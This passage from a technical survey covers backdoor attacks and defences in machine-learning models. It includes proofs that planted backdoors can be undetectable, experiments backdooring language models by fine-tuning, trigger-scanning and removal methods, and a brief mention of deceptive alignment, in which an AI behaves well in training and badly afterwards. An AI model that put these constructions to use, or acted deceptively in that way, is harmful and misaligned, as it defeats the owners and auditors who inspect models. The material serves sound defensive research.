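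Flynn and colleagues tested how a trigger's direction affects an attack on ResNet-18, using 20 principal directions of the image data as triggers, all with a strength of 0.5. The attack worked best along directions in which the data varied little. Such a trigger may be small in pixel terms but large compared with the normal variation in its direction. This could help a defender who looks for unusual patterns of variance in the training data.

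Wang and colleagues reached the same conclusion about direction earlier, using bounds on error instead of exact formulas. They call an attack successful if the poisoned model's errors, on both clean and triggered inputs, shrink as fast with the number of training examples n as a clean model's errors on clean inputs. For Gaussian data and a fixed poison fraction, the best trigger direction is the one in which the data vary least, and the trigger's length must be of order √(ln n). The length has to grow because the standard for success becomes stricter as n rises, but going from 10,000 to a million examples increases √(ln n) by only 22%.

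If the data don't vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any size along it succeeds in the long run. Manoj and Blum's linear example uses the same empty space. Real images only approximately meet this condition. Wang and colleagues found that WaNet and two adaptive attacks changed low-variance directions the most, relative to each direction's normal variation. BadNets is very effective even though it showed this pattern less clearly, so a low-variance direction helps but isn't necessary.

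### A single poisoned example

Wang and colleagues' bound on errors for triggered inputs has a term proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the poison fraction, so the bound becomes useless when poison is very rare. They left open when an attack can succeed by poisoning a vanishing share of the data. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that one poisoned example can be enough, even if the attacker doesn't know any of the other training examples.

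Their theorem for linear classifiers uses the hinge loss, which pushes each example's score past 1 on the correct side, and a regularisation parameter C. The n clean inputs have length at most R. The poisoned one has length r and a random direction, and t is a bound on the cosine of its angle with any clean input. At the end of training, the weight vector is C times a sum of the examples that have not passed 1, each multiplied by its label. If the poisoned example were among them, it would add Cr² to its own score, while the clean examples could subtract at most CntRr. Its score would then exceed 1, a contradiction, whenever

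r > ½ · (ntR + √(n²t²R² + 4/C)).

So training must give the poisoned example a score of at least 1. Adding a large enough multiple of that example to any clean input then produces the attacker's label.

The drawback is the size of the poisoned example. With 50,000 examples of 3,072 coordinates, there is a 95% probability that a random direction has a cosine below about 0.1 with every example. The theorem then requires a poisoned example nearly 5,000 times as long as R, which anyone screening the data could notice. Peinemann and colleagues state that they don't study stealth. In their experiments on image, text and tabular data, the attack succeeded completely with much smaller examples and no observable loss of clean performance.

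If the clean data have no component along the poisoned direction, t can be zero and the required length is 1/√C, however many clean examples there are. The linear model then gives exactly the same outputs on clean data as it would without the poison. The length a single poisoned example needs therefore depends more on its overlap with the clean data than on the number of clean examples.

Limiting the influence of each training example doesn't always prevent this kind of manipulation. *The Poison of Dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) studies robust training methods that impose such a limit, for linear and logistic regression on random data. These methods are guaranteed to fail once the number of parameters exceeds a fixed multiple of (H/P)², where H is the number of honest examples and P the number of poisoned ones. Halving the number of poisoned examples therefore quadruples this threshold. Roughly,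 honest examples pull a large model's parameters in many different directions and mostly cancel out, while poisoned examples can all pull the same way. The result covers any manipulation of the model, so it doesn't ensure that clean accuracy stays high.

### Where the simple models stop

The exact theories cover two-class classification with mislabelled poisoned examples and a trigger that adds the same vector to every input. They don't cover WaNet, whose warp changes each image differently, or clean-label attacks, whose poisoned examples are correctly labelled. They also describe only the model that minimises the training loss, not the steps that lead to it. They can therefore explain why a model can have a backdoor and still do the clean task well, but not how early in training the backdoor appears or whether later training would remove it.

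The exponent of one quarter is probably specific to the neuron Seddik and Seddik chose. A linear response to the trigger gives an exponent of one half and a squared response gives one quarter, so a different activation function may well give another value. They leave general activation functions, finite training sets and learned feature directions to future work.

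## Backdoors that no efficient inspection can find

A model can learn a trigger without losing clean accuracy, but its weights must still encode the rule. The computational explanation for why the backdoor stays hidden is that an inspector can have all the evidence and still be unable to find it in a feasible amount of time. Public-key encryption relies on the same kind of difficulty, since a public key determines the matching private key, but nobody knows a fast way to compute the private key from it.

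The theorems behind this explanation cover backdoors planted through the randomness used in training or by changing the weights directly, but not rules that a model learns only from poisoned labels.

### Two kinds of undetectability

Suppose an inspector receives one model and has to decide whether it is honest or backdoored. The advantage of a test is

|Pr[it flags a backdoored model] − Pr[it flags an honest model]|,

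which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

Statistical undetectability means that every test has a small advantage, however slow it is. The largest advantage any test can have equals the total variation distance between the two distributions of models,

½ ∫ |p(w) − q(w)| dw,

where p and q are the probability densities of the weights w with and without the backdoor. Computational undetectability limits only efficient tests, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The two distributions can then be completely different, provided that no efficient test picks up the difference.

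Every computational guarantee rests on the assumption that certain problems are hard, because nobody has proved that they are. One such assumption concerns lattices, which are grids of points made by adding whole-number multiples of some starting vectors. In hundreds of dimensions, finding a lattice point unusually close to the origin appears infeasible, and encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on this.

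The other concerns sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA). Given a set of random vectors with d coordinates each, the task is to decide whether they are pure noise or vary slightly more along one hidden direction that involves only k coordinates. With unlimited time, one could check every set of k coordinates, but for d = 512 and k = 22 there are about 2 × 10³⁸ such sets. Researchers believe no efficient method works when the extra variance is small enough. Such a method would also solve the planted clique problem of finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network.

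### Guarantees for models with random features

Goldwasser and colleagues show, assuming only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), that any training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that no efficient black-box test can recognise from its outputs. They also prove the stronger result that even someone who reads all the weights can't efficiently find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. Reading the weights may still reveal that this signature-based backdoor exists.

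"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives white-box guarantees for two kinds of network with one hidden layer. In both, the hidden units have fixed random weights, and only the output layer is trained. The inspector may see the weights, the training data and even the random numbers used in training. The backdoor is still undetectable if lattice problems are hard, for hidden units that compute cosines (random Fourier features), or if sparse PCA is hard, for ReLU units. Defences that look for directions of unusual variance must fail here, since any that worked would also solve the underlying hard problem.

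Goldwasser and colleagues list four ways in which such backdoors differ from natural adversarial examples:

- They can exist even if honest training always produces a model with no adversarial examples.
- Using one requires a secret key, whereas anyone might exploit a natural adversarial example.
- They can get in through the random numbers even if the owner verifies that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm.
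- They need a much smaller change to the input, of order d^ε for some small constant ε, compared with about √d for natural adversarial examples. Here d is the number of input coordinates.

If an attacker backdoored a perfectly robust training algorithm, the resulting model would have an adversarial example near every input, yet no efficient test could distinguish it from a robust model. No efficient procedure for certifying robustness could therefore pass the honestly trained models and reject the backdoored ones, because that procedure would itself be such a test.

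The difference in size depends on how distance is measured. The √d figure applies to the number of coordinates changed, as in the theorem about random bits. The contrast is less clear in Euclidean distance because, by the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, natural errors for images spread evenly over a cube are about 0.95 away regardless of the number of dimensions.

The need for a secret key is also less of a barrier than it seems. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that the 2022 paper doesn't analyse whether people without the key can do just as well. They report that, for the lattice-based version, people without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, and they credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The undetectability theorem still holds, but it doesn't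 guarantee that only the attacker can manipulate the classifier. In the loan example, the bank couldn't tell that its classifier had a backdoor, but a customer with a copy of the classifier might not need to pay the firm.

### A guarantee against every test

Bogdanov and colleagues build this comparison with outsiders into their definition of a backdoor. An ordinary trigger switches the label with a small change to the input, whereas their key changes the input and leaves the output almost unchanged. The backdoor in their theorem doesn't let an attacker flip a label or pick a target output. It could still do harm in a system that matches inputs by comparing their outputs, such as face recognition, because two different inputs would appear to be the same.

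For a model M and two different inputs x and x′, call the distance ‖M(x′) − M(x)‖ the gap. The key is a vector that the attacker can add to any input to get a partner with a tiny gap. The strength of the backdoor is

(smallest gap an efficient search can find without the key) / (largest gap the key produces).

A strength above 1 means that the key gives its owner something nobody else can get. The theorem sets three conditions:

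- The first layer multiplies the n input values by an m × n matrix of independent Gaussian numbers. Training leaves this matrix frozen, and m is much smaller than n, so the layer compresses the input.
- The later layers stretch all distances by roughly similar factors. Their distortion β is the largest factor divided by the smallest.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

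Any efficient training algorithm that meets these conditions has a backdoored version. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the total variation distance between the honest and backdoored models is at most √(m/n), and the strength is at least

2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)).

The limit on total variation distance hides the backdoor's existence from every test, even one with unlimited time. The key is hidden only computationally, under the lattice assumption, because an exhaustive search would find a vector that works as well as the key. Finding such a vector wouldn't prove tampering, though, since honest models of this kind have them too.

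The second condition excludes most ordinary classifiers. A final layer that turns hundreds of features into ten class scores must give the same scores to some very different sets of features, which makes its distortion infinite. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore demonstrated the backdoor on an embedding model, which turns each picture of clothing into a vector for other programs to use. A simple classifier using these vectors was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so the conditions still allow useful learning.

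The trainer could also use the key legitimately, to prove who trained the model. They would reveal two inputs with implausibly close outputs, which nobody else could have found.

### Why the number of solutions matters

Call a vector of +1s and −1s a solution for a matrix A if multiplying it by A gives almost zero, with no entry larger than κ√n. Let N(A) be the number of solutions. For a random Gaussian matrix, its average is

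E[N] = 2ⁿ · φᵐ,

where φ is the probability that a standard normal number lies between −κ and κ. Solutions are likely to exist as long as κ is at least of order 2^(−n/m). The best efficient algorithm that Bogdanov and colleagues cite finds them only when κ is about √(m/n), which is far larger. The attacker's power comes from this gap between what exists and what anyone can find.

A backdoored matrix always comes with a solution, so matrices with many solutions turn up more often than they would by chance. The probability density of a backdoored matrix is exactly the honest density multiplied by N(A)/E[N]. If every matrix had the same number of solutions, this factor would always be 1 and the two distributions would be identical. The proof therefore has to show that N(A) is concentrated, meaning that it rarely strays far from its average. It measures the spread by

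D = ln(E[N²] / E[N]²),

which is zero if N never varies. The total variation distance is at most √(D/2). With κ close to the smallest value at which solutions exist, D is of order (m/n) · log(n/m), plus a term that vanishes as m grows. Taking the square root gives the √(m/n) in the theorem, up to the logarithm.

Some cryptographic hash functions have so much algebraic symmetry that every instance has the same number of solutions. A matrix A of real numbers has no such symmetry, and the number of solutions, N(A), varies from one matrix to another. This variation comes mainly from pairs of nearly perpendicular vectors. Each of these pairs is only weakly related, but in high dimensions they vastly outnumber the pairs of similar vectors, which a matrix maps to similar places.

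The √(m/n) bound is close to the best possible, because a simple test, adding up the matrix's squared entries, nearly reaches it. For an honestly generated matrix, this total averages mn and typically varies by about √(2mn). Making the matrix almost cancel one vector removes a little of its randomness and lowers the total by about m, which gives the test an advantage of order √(m/n). This advantage shrinks as the compression increases, but far too slowly to be negligible in the cryptographic sense.

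The table shows the formulas' values for several layer sizes, again without constants, logarithmic factors or distortion. The last column uses a normal approximation for the sum of the squared entries.

| Input values n | First-layer outputs m | √(m/n) | 2^(n/m) / √(nm) | Advantage of the simple test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 256 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 784 | 78 | 0.32 | 4 | 0.09 |
| 784 | 28 | 0.19 | 1.8 million | 0.05 |
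| 150,528 | 388 | 0.05 | about 10¹¹³ | 0.01 |

More compression makes the backdoor both stealthier and stronger, but the first layer then keeps less information about the input. Distortion can cancel much of the strength. Leaky ReLU units at their usual setting shrink negative values a hundredfold, so the guarantee weakens by a factor of 100 with each layer. Four layers would more than cancel the 1.8 million in the third row.

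The first row uses the layer size from the clothing demonstration, and at that size the theorem guarantees nothing useful. An inspector with several models from the same trainer could also combine the evidence. Over 25 independently backdoored layers of that size, the average total would be about two standard errors below the honest value. Bogdanov and colleagues leave precise estimates of the total variation distance for practical sizes to future work.

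They also tested how hard the key is to match, using single layers with n = 100 and m equal to 10, 20 or 30. The key's gaps were 200 to 400 million times smaller than the best that three search methods could find. But these keys are much stronger than the theorem allows at that size, and a matrix without a backdoor would almost certainly have no solution as good, so an exhaustive search could in principle expose the tampering. They accept that the statistical guarantee no longer applies to such strong keys, but suggest that a computational one may still hold. They report that the rows of a backdoored matrix passed a standard test for normality, but this is weak support because the test isn't designed to find a hidden direction.

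### A sparse secret in a pretrained network

In most modern networks, training changes every layer. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) try to extend the white-box guarantee to pretrained image classifiers. Their backdoor changes only the fully connected layers at the end of the network, adding a signal along a secret sparse direction and Gaussian noise to cover it. The honest model in their proof is the same pretrained network with the noise but without the signal.

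The link to sparse PCA is direct. Take the altered weight vectors in one layer, subtract the original weights and rescale. In the honest model, what remains is pure noise. In the backdoored model, it is noise with extra variance θ along one direction that involves k of the d coordinates. If there are t altered vectors, the sparse PCA assumption says that no efficient test has a constant advantage when θ grows more slowly than

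k · √(log d / t).

An efficient detector for the backdoor would therefore break the assumption. The theorem guarantees only that the advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider, and gives no rate.

Choudhary and colleagues tested nine combinations of network and dataset with Neural Cleanse and two newer trigger-inversion methods, FeatureRE and UNICORN. The mean advantage was 0.12 overall, 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN. FeatureRE's low score is weak evidence of stealth, because the method classified every model the same way in eight of the nine settings. UNICORN's advantage reached 0.50 in two settings, but each setting had only ten backdoored and ten honest models, so one or two gaps of that size among 27 comparisons could be due to chance.

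The backdoor worked on 93.5% to 99.6% of triggered CIFAR-10 images and on 61% to 96% of those in the other two datasets. Clean accuracy was 1.5 to 8 percentage points below the baseline, according to the paper's summary, but the average drop in individual settings ranges from 0.2 points for a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 to 9.1 points for the image network ResNet-18 on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs.

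These losses suggest that the theorem doesn't apply to the models in the experiments. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so if no efficient test could separate the two kinds of model, their accuracy would be nearly the same. On SVHN, ResNet-18 was 94.3% accurate with the noise alone and 85.2% accurate with the backdoor. An inspector who knows what accuracy to expect could use that difference to help detect the backdoor.

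The signal in the experiments was also far stronger than the formula's threshold. At the sizes tested, the threshold is about k or less, while the experiments used values of θ between 128 and 1,164 times k. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this is compatible with their theorem because the ratio doesn't grow systematically with the width of the layer. That may satisfy a condition about growth, but it gives no reason to expect the hardness result to apply to these networks. With so much extra variance, an inspector who can subtract the original weights should be able to find the hidden direction with ordinary principal component analysis, and the proof is meant to hold even against such an inspector. Most people who download a model don't have the original weights, which may be why the three detectors did poorly.

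The paper concludes that defenders should put more effort into neutralising backdoors without first detecting them.

### The choice of honest model

A proof of undetectability always compares backdoored models with some distribution of honest ones, so its value depends on the choice of that distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues and Bogdanov and colleagues use the models that the same training algorithm would produce with untampered random numbers, which are what the owner asked for. They can do this because part of each network is random and follows a known distribution. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of a fully trained network's weights, so Choudhary and colleagues had to create one by adding noise to a single network. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* objects that this distribution does not occur naturally.

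Choudhary and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that whether a model has a backdoor depends only on how it behaves. The noise alone hardly changes the network's behaviour, since the noisy and original versions agreed on at least 97% of test images in every setting. A detector that flagged the noisy version would therefore raise a false alarm.

This is a good answer if the inspector has to accept every harmless model. But a website that hosts models could reject any file that shows signs of added noise. If honest providers seldom add noise, this policy would block the backdoored model while rejecting few harmless ones. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that the backdoored model is hard to tell apart from the harmless noisy one, and the website would reject both.

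Bogdanov and colleagues make a related criticism of the 2024 construction that hides a backdoor by obfuscating the network. They point out that its models without backdoors must also contain obfuscated circuits, which makes them less natural than ordinary networks.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* uses ordinarily trained networks as its honest models, but does not prove that its backdoor is undetectable. The backdoor strengthens a direction the network already uses to separate two classes, whereas the other constructions hide a random one. The paper conjectures that, for suitable settings, no practical test can tell whether an attacker or normal training made that direction strong, even if the inspector can estimate which direction it is. The conjecture covers only inspectors who can't train clean models for comparison. The main theoretical argument for it is that trained weights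 already contain many strong directions and nobody knows a test that would single out the planted one. That is weaker evidence than a reduction to a problem that many people have tried to solve.

In experiments on 16 pairs of classes, the triggers worked on 85% to 100% of images from the source class, and Neural Cleanse detected none of the backdoors. However, the same triggers had success rates from 0% to 96% on clean networks. For two types of white blood cell, changing the weights raised the success rate from 0% to 89%. For fat tissue misread as background, the rate rose only from 96% to 100%, so the backdoor added little. Clean accuracy was almost unchanged in many cases, but in one it fell from 93% to 84%, a drop an owner could notice without inspecting the weights.

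## When a hidden rule can be recovered, flagged or removed with a guarantee

The undetectability theorems don't cover rules that a model learns only from poisoned labels, and for those rules Kaneko's theorem favours the defender. Other theorems show when a defender can flag a triggered input, or remove a backdoor without finding it, even if the attacker chose the entire model. Each guarantee assumes that the attacker lacks some choice, so its value depends on whether real attackers lack it too.

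### Installing a rule means learning it

Kaneko represents the trigger rule as a function V, which is 1 on triggered inputs and 0 on all others. The attacker's training procedure, Train, receives a sample S of inputs x labelled with V(x), and no other information about V. The inputs in S must come from the same distribution as those on which the attacker later uses the backdoor. For a model M, let B(M, x) be 1 if M gives the attacker's chosen output on x, and 0 otherwise.

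The main lemma follows almost directly from these definitions:

1. Suppose training on S produces a model that misses a share ε₁ of triggered inputs and misfires on a share ε₀ of the others.
2. Define h(x) = B(Train(S), x). To compute h, one trains on S and checks whether the resulting model gives the attacker's output on x.
3. So h predicts V from labelled examples, which makes the whole procedure a learning algorithm for V. Its error rate is ε₁ · Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ · Pr[V(x) = 0], which is never more than the larger of ε₁ and ε₀.

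For example, if the backdoor misses 5% of triggered inputs, misfires on 1% of the others, and half of all inputs are triggered, then h is wrong 3% of the time.

Poisoning can install a rule only if an efficient algorithm can learn it. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and get an equally good copy of the rule. This relies on Kaneko's assumption that everything about the procedure except V is public.

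Adding a secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the key is part of the input or the system prompt, a white-box defender can read it. If it is in the weights, it can only have got there through the labels, so the lemma still applies.

### Experiments on four language models

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Each rule multiplied the numbers by secret weights, added the results, took the remainder after division by 1,024, and counted the list as triggered if the remainder was at least 512. In the simple version, one weight was 1 and the rest were 0, so a list was triggered if the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. Cryptographers base encryption on the problem of recovering this kind of rule, but with much longer lists.

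The attacker fine-tuned each model to answer triggered lists with a fixed phrase. The defender fine-tuned the same base model on the same number of labelled lists to detect whether a list was triggered. The table shows their accuracy on new lists after training with 10,000 triggered examples. Half of the lists were triggered, so guessing gives 0.50.

| Model | Simple rule, attacker | Simple rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
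|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

With only ten triggered examples, both sides were close to chance even on the simple rule, and their accuracy rose together as the number of examples grew. Both rules were secret, so secrecy alone doesn't protect a rule from recovery.

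The models reached an accuracy of 0.82 to 0.87 on the lists they had trained on, but they had memorised examples without learning the hard rule. Kaneko doesn't count this as a working backdoor, since it fails on new triggers. However, an attacker who needs only a few fixed inputs could reuse memorised ones, and a defender who had never seen those inputs would learn little from other examples. Lists of 16 numbers are also too short to make the problem cryptographically hard. In this experiment, the models couldn't learn the rule through ordinary fine-tuning, which is enough to stop an attacker who relies on that method.

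A second experiment used a trigger made of k separate strings that all had to appear in the text. Kaneko tried training sets of increasing size, each roughly three times as large as the last, and found the smallest that brought the error down to 5% for each k from 1 to 10. The defender needed either the same size as the attacker or the next size up. Three published attacks, which use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as triggers, gave similar results. The attacker's accuracy averaged 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90, and the defender's averaged 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88. These attacks can evade particular detectors, but that didn't make their rules harder to learn from examples.

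### Getting hold of triggered inputs

In practice, the main obstacle is getting representative triggered inputs. Kaneko suggests that they might come from deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave or from investigating a past attack, but an owner who has just downloaded a model has neither.

Trigger inversion can sometimes replace the true labels. In the experiment with k strings, Kaneko also used an inversion method called Piccolo to propose likely triggers, then labelled them by checking whether the model gave the attacker's response. For one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. For three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many examples. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also used the exact response the attacker wanted, which many defenders don't know.

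Another option is to sample from the suspect model, which may reproduce poisoned examples it has memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this on a model with a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor, and that sample wouldn't have triggered it. Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, builds on the same idea. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models trained to write insecure code, but it has no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that depend on context.

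*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to search for a trigger without triggered examples or any output from the suspect model. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary, and compares the scores with those of a few clean fine-tuned models. In two small language models, the highest-ranked token belonged to the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors. An auditor could use such a token to guess the phrase and then generate triggered examples. But when Khilar trained eight backdoored models with a penalty on this measurement, the method failed on all of them, and the backdoors still worked every time.

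Khilar calls the result an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim, but this is only partly right. Kaneko proves that recovery is possible once the defender has examples, and doesn't address how to find a trigger without them. Some removal methods also depend on finding the trigger first. The method for language models in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), for instance, requires the defender to know both the trigger and how the attacker inserts it.

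### Flagging a triggered input as it arrives

A defender may not need the rule at all if they can recognise a triggered input when somebody submits it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest classifier f from a known family. Its outputs are 0 and 1.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger, x*.
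3. The attacker chooses a backdoored classifier f* from the same family. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a new random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and must say which.

The defender sees a complete description of the classifier and can draw more random inputs, but doesn't know what f would output on the input in question. The attacker knows the defender's method.

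With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the family's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that it can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane have a VC dimension of 3, because a line can separate three points in all eight ways if they don't lie in a row, but no set of four points allows all 16. If the VC dimension is d, the defender's best probability of winning is

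max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor".

To see why the defender can't do better, suppose that only d inputs ever occur, all equally often, and that the family contains every possible labelling of them. If the honest labels are random, the attacker can flip the label on x* and still have a member of the family, changing only a fraction ε = 1/d of the labels. The defender can't infer the honest label on x* from the other labels, so it has to guess.

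When ε is much smaller than 1/d, the defender can win by retraining. They draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs, label them with the suspect classifier, and use them to predict the label of the input in question. At least four in five sets drawn this way contain no input on which f and f* disagree, so most predictions rely only on labels the backdoor did not change. The defender repeats this many times, takes a majority vote, and flags the input if the vote differs from the suspect classifier's answer. The chance of failure is provably at most about 15dε. With d = 1,000 and a backdoor that changes one input in a million, this bound is 1.5%.

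So a rare trigger, which a test set is likely to miss, is easier to flag in this game. But a large network's VC dimension, d, is usually at least comparable to its number of parameters. If d is a billion, the bound of 15dε is better than guessing only for backdoors that change fewer than one input in 30 billion.

### Why the trigger must be random

The theorem would fail if the attacker knew the trigger x* before choosing the honest classifier f. Christiano and colleagues show this with a family of VC dimension 1, in which each classifier outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. Suppose that all inputs are equally likely. The attacker chooses f to output 1 on x*, and the backdoored classifier f* to output 1 on another random input instead. Whether given f or f*, the defender sees a classifier that outputs 1 on a single random input, together with an input on which it almost certainly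 outputs 0. No defender can therefore do better than guessing, although f and f* differ on only two inputs.

If f is chosen before the trigger, the attacker loses this option. The honest classifier f almost certainly outputs 0 on x*, so f* must output 1 there. The defender wins nearly every time by flagging any input on which the classifier it receives outputs 1.

The game therefore models an attacker who must make a model fail on an input that somebody else supplies. The BadNets attacker has more freedom because they can choose a square that never occurs in ordinary data. Christiano and colleagues are mainly interested in backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well in training but badly when it notices that training is over. They acknowledge that the analogy is weak on this point, since the occasion for bad behaviour is not random.

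### What efficient defenders can do

The retraining defence uses a prediction method that takes exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn every classifier in the family from random examples, the defender can use it instead, so an efficient defence exists when ε is small enough.

The reverse isn't always true, because a defender can sometimes exploit how a classifier reaches its answer. A decision tree, for example, asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If the input consists of random bits, it reaches a particular leaf at depth k with probability 2^(−k), so it rarely ends up very deep in a tree of moderate size.

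Suppose the trigger x* reaches a leaf at depth k in the honest tree and one at depth k* in the backdoored tree. The two trees disagree on every input that reaches both leaves, which is at least a share 2^(−(k + k*)) of all inputs. If the backdoor changes very few inputs, k + k* must therefore be large. Because the trigger is random, it is unlikely to be deep in the honest tree, so it must be deep in the backdoored one. With 1,000 leaves and a backdoor that changes at most 2^(−60) of inputs, the defender can flag any input that reaches depth 30. This misses the trigger in about one case in a million, and false alarms are equally rare. The check takes no longer than running the tree once.

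No such defence exists for general Boolean circuits, the networks of logic gates that can represent any computation, if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation both exist. This kind of obfuscation rewrites circuits so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two circuits that do the same thing. Christiano and colleagues use these two cryptographic assumptions to build an honest circuit and a backdoored one that disagree only on x*. An efficient defender who is given x* and the full circuit can do only negligibly better than guessing. A defender with unlimited computing time would win almost every time, because ε is tiny compared with the inverse of the VC dimension, so the obstacle is computational, as in the undetectability theorems.

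Kaneko reconciles this result with the poisoning theorem by pointing out that the attacker in the game chooses the function directly. An obfuscated circuit of this kind would be too hard for a model to learn from labels, so an attacker couldn't install it by poisoning the labels. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether efficient defence is possible for shallow circuits, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input's size.

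### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can also try to correct the model's answers without determining whether it has a backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives methods that provably do this for some tasks. They build on random self-reduction, which works out the answer to one question from the answers to several random ones.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, but somebody has altered it to give 0 for 27 + 45 instead of 72. The user can still get the right answer by picking a random number, say 38, and asking for 27 + 38 = 65, 45 − 38 = 7 and 65 + 7 = 72. These sums avoid the altered entry, and the user doesn't need to know it exists.

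This also works if many answers are wrong, as long as the errors are scattered at random. If 15% of answers are wrong and the modulus is large, all three steps are right about 61% of the time, and a majority vote over 101 attempts is right about 99% of the time. But an attacker could defeat this simple version by corrupting every sum that involves 27. The paper's methods for learned models prevent this by making each question, on its own, look like a randomly drawn ordinary input. An attacker can't corrupt the answers to many such questions without visibly lowering the model's accuracy.

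The same requirement explains why randomised smoothing, which averages over small changes to an input, isn't enough. It can protect against adversarial examples, but an attacker who targets one input can also corrupt everything near it.

The guarantee is that the corrected answers are essentially the same whichever accurate model the attacker supplied. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove this for three classes of task, in each case assuming that inputs are spread uniformly:

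- Linear functions. To correct the answer at x*, the defender picks two random points on a line through x*, asks the model about both, and extends the straight line between the answers to x*. They repeat this and take the median. The number of questions doesn't depend on the number of input coordinates n, and the defender needs no labelled examples.
- Polynomials of degree d. The method is the same, but with d + 1 points on the line and a curve instead of a straight line.
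- Fourier-heavy functions of n bits. One can write any function of n bits as a weighted sum of parities, which record whether an even or odd number of certain bits are on. In this class, every weight that isn't zero has size at least τ. The defender questions the model to find out which parities matter, then estimates their weights from fresh labelled examples. The result is a complete clean model. Shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few bits belong to this class for suitable τ.

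These methods need only the model's outputs, so they work against backdoors that no efficient inspection can find. The attacker may choose which input to target, but the true answers must come from nature rather than the attacker, and must lie close to one of these classes. In the game of Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, the attacker chooses the honest classifier and the trigger is chosen at random.

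These guarantees require the suspect model to be extremely accurate. In high dimensions, two random points on the line are usually closer to each other than to x*, so extending the line magnifies errors by a factor of order n. With n = 3,072, the basic linear method guarantees an error below δ only if the suspect model is accurate to within δ/61,440 on most inputs. A second version, which also uses labelled examples and assumes harmless noise in them, reduces the growth to about n^0.9. For yes-or-no answers that depend on at most log₂ n bits, τ can be as small as 2/n. With n = 100, the theorem then applies only if the model errs on at most one input in 360,000.

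The approach also cannot work for every task. If the true labels have no structure, the defender can learn nothing from the model's answers to some questions about the rest, and correcting the model is no easier than training a new one. Nobody has shown that photographs or text fit any of the three classes, and the paper presents its results as preliminary evidence.

### Which guarantee applies where

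Two further results apply when defenders can examine the suspect examples. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) shows that, under certain assumptions, adversarial training on the suspect data either detects the poison or produces a classifier that resists the backdoor. *RPP* (2026) gives a guaranteed way to detect individual poisoned samples from a classifier's outputs under random noise. The guarantee requires the trigger's size to satisfy a bound and assumes that noise lowers the model's confidence in the attacker's label.

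The table sets these results beside those that favour the attacker.

| How the backdoor gets in | What the defender has | What the theorem guarantees | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned data | As many labelled examples as the attacker used, triggered and untriggered | The defender can learn the rule (Kaneko) | Nothing else in training depends on the rule |
| Poisoned data | The training set | Detection of the poison, or a resistant classifier (*A Geometric Approach*) | Enough poisoned examples, plus further assumptions |
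| Poisoned data | Suspect samples and the model's outputs | Detection of individual samples (*RPP*) | Conditions on trigger size and the effect of noise |
| Training randomness | All weights and the training data | No efficient test finds the backdoor (the 2022 theorems) | Random-feature networks with one hidden layer; hard lattice or sparse PCA problems |
| Any change within an efficiently learnable family | The full model, one input to judge and random inputs | Efficient flagging of the trigger (Christiano and colleagues) | Random trigger; very few inputs changed |
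| Direct choice of a general circuit | The same | No efficient method reliably flags the trigger (Christiano and colleagues) | One-way functions and obfuscation exist |
| Any channel | The model's outputs, and sometimes fresh labelled examples | Removal without detection (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues) | Very accurate model; uniform inputs; true answers close to a linear, polynomial or Fourier-heavy function |

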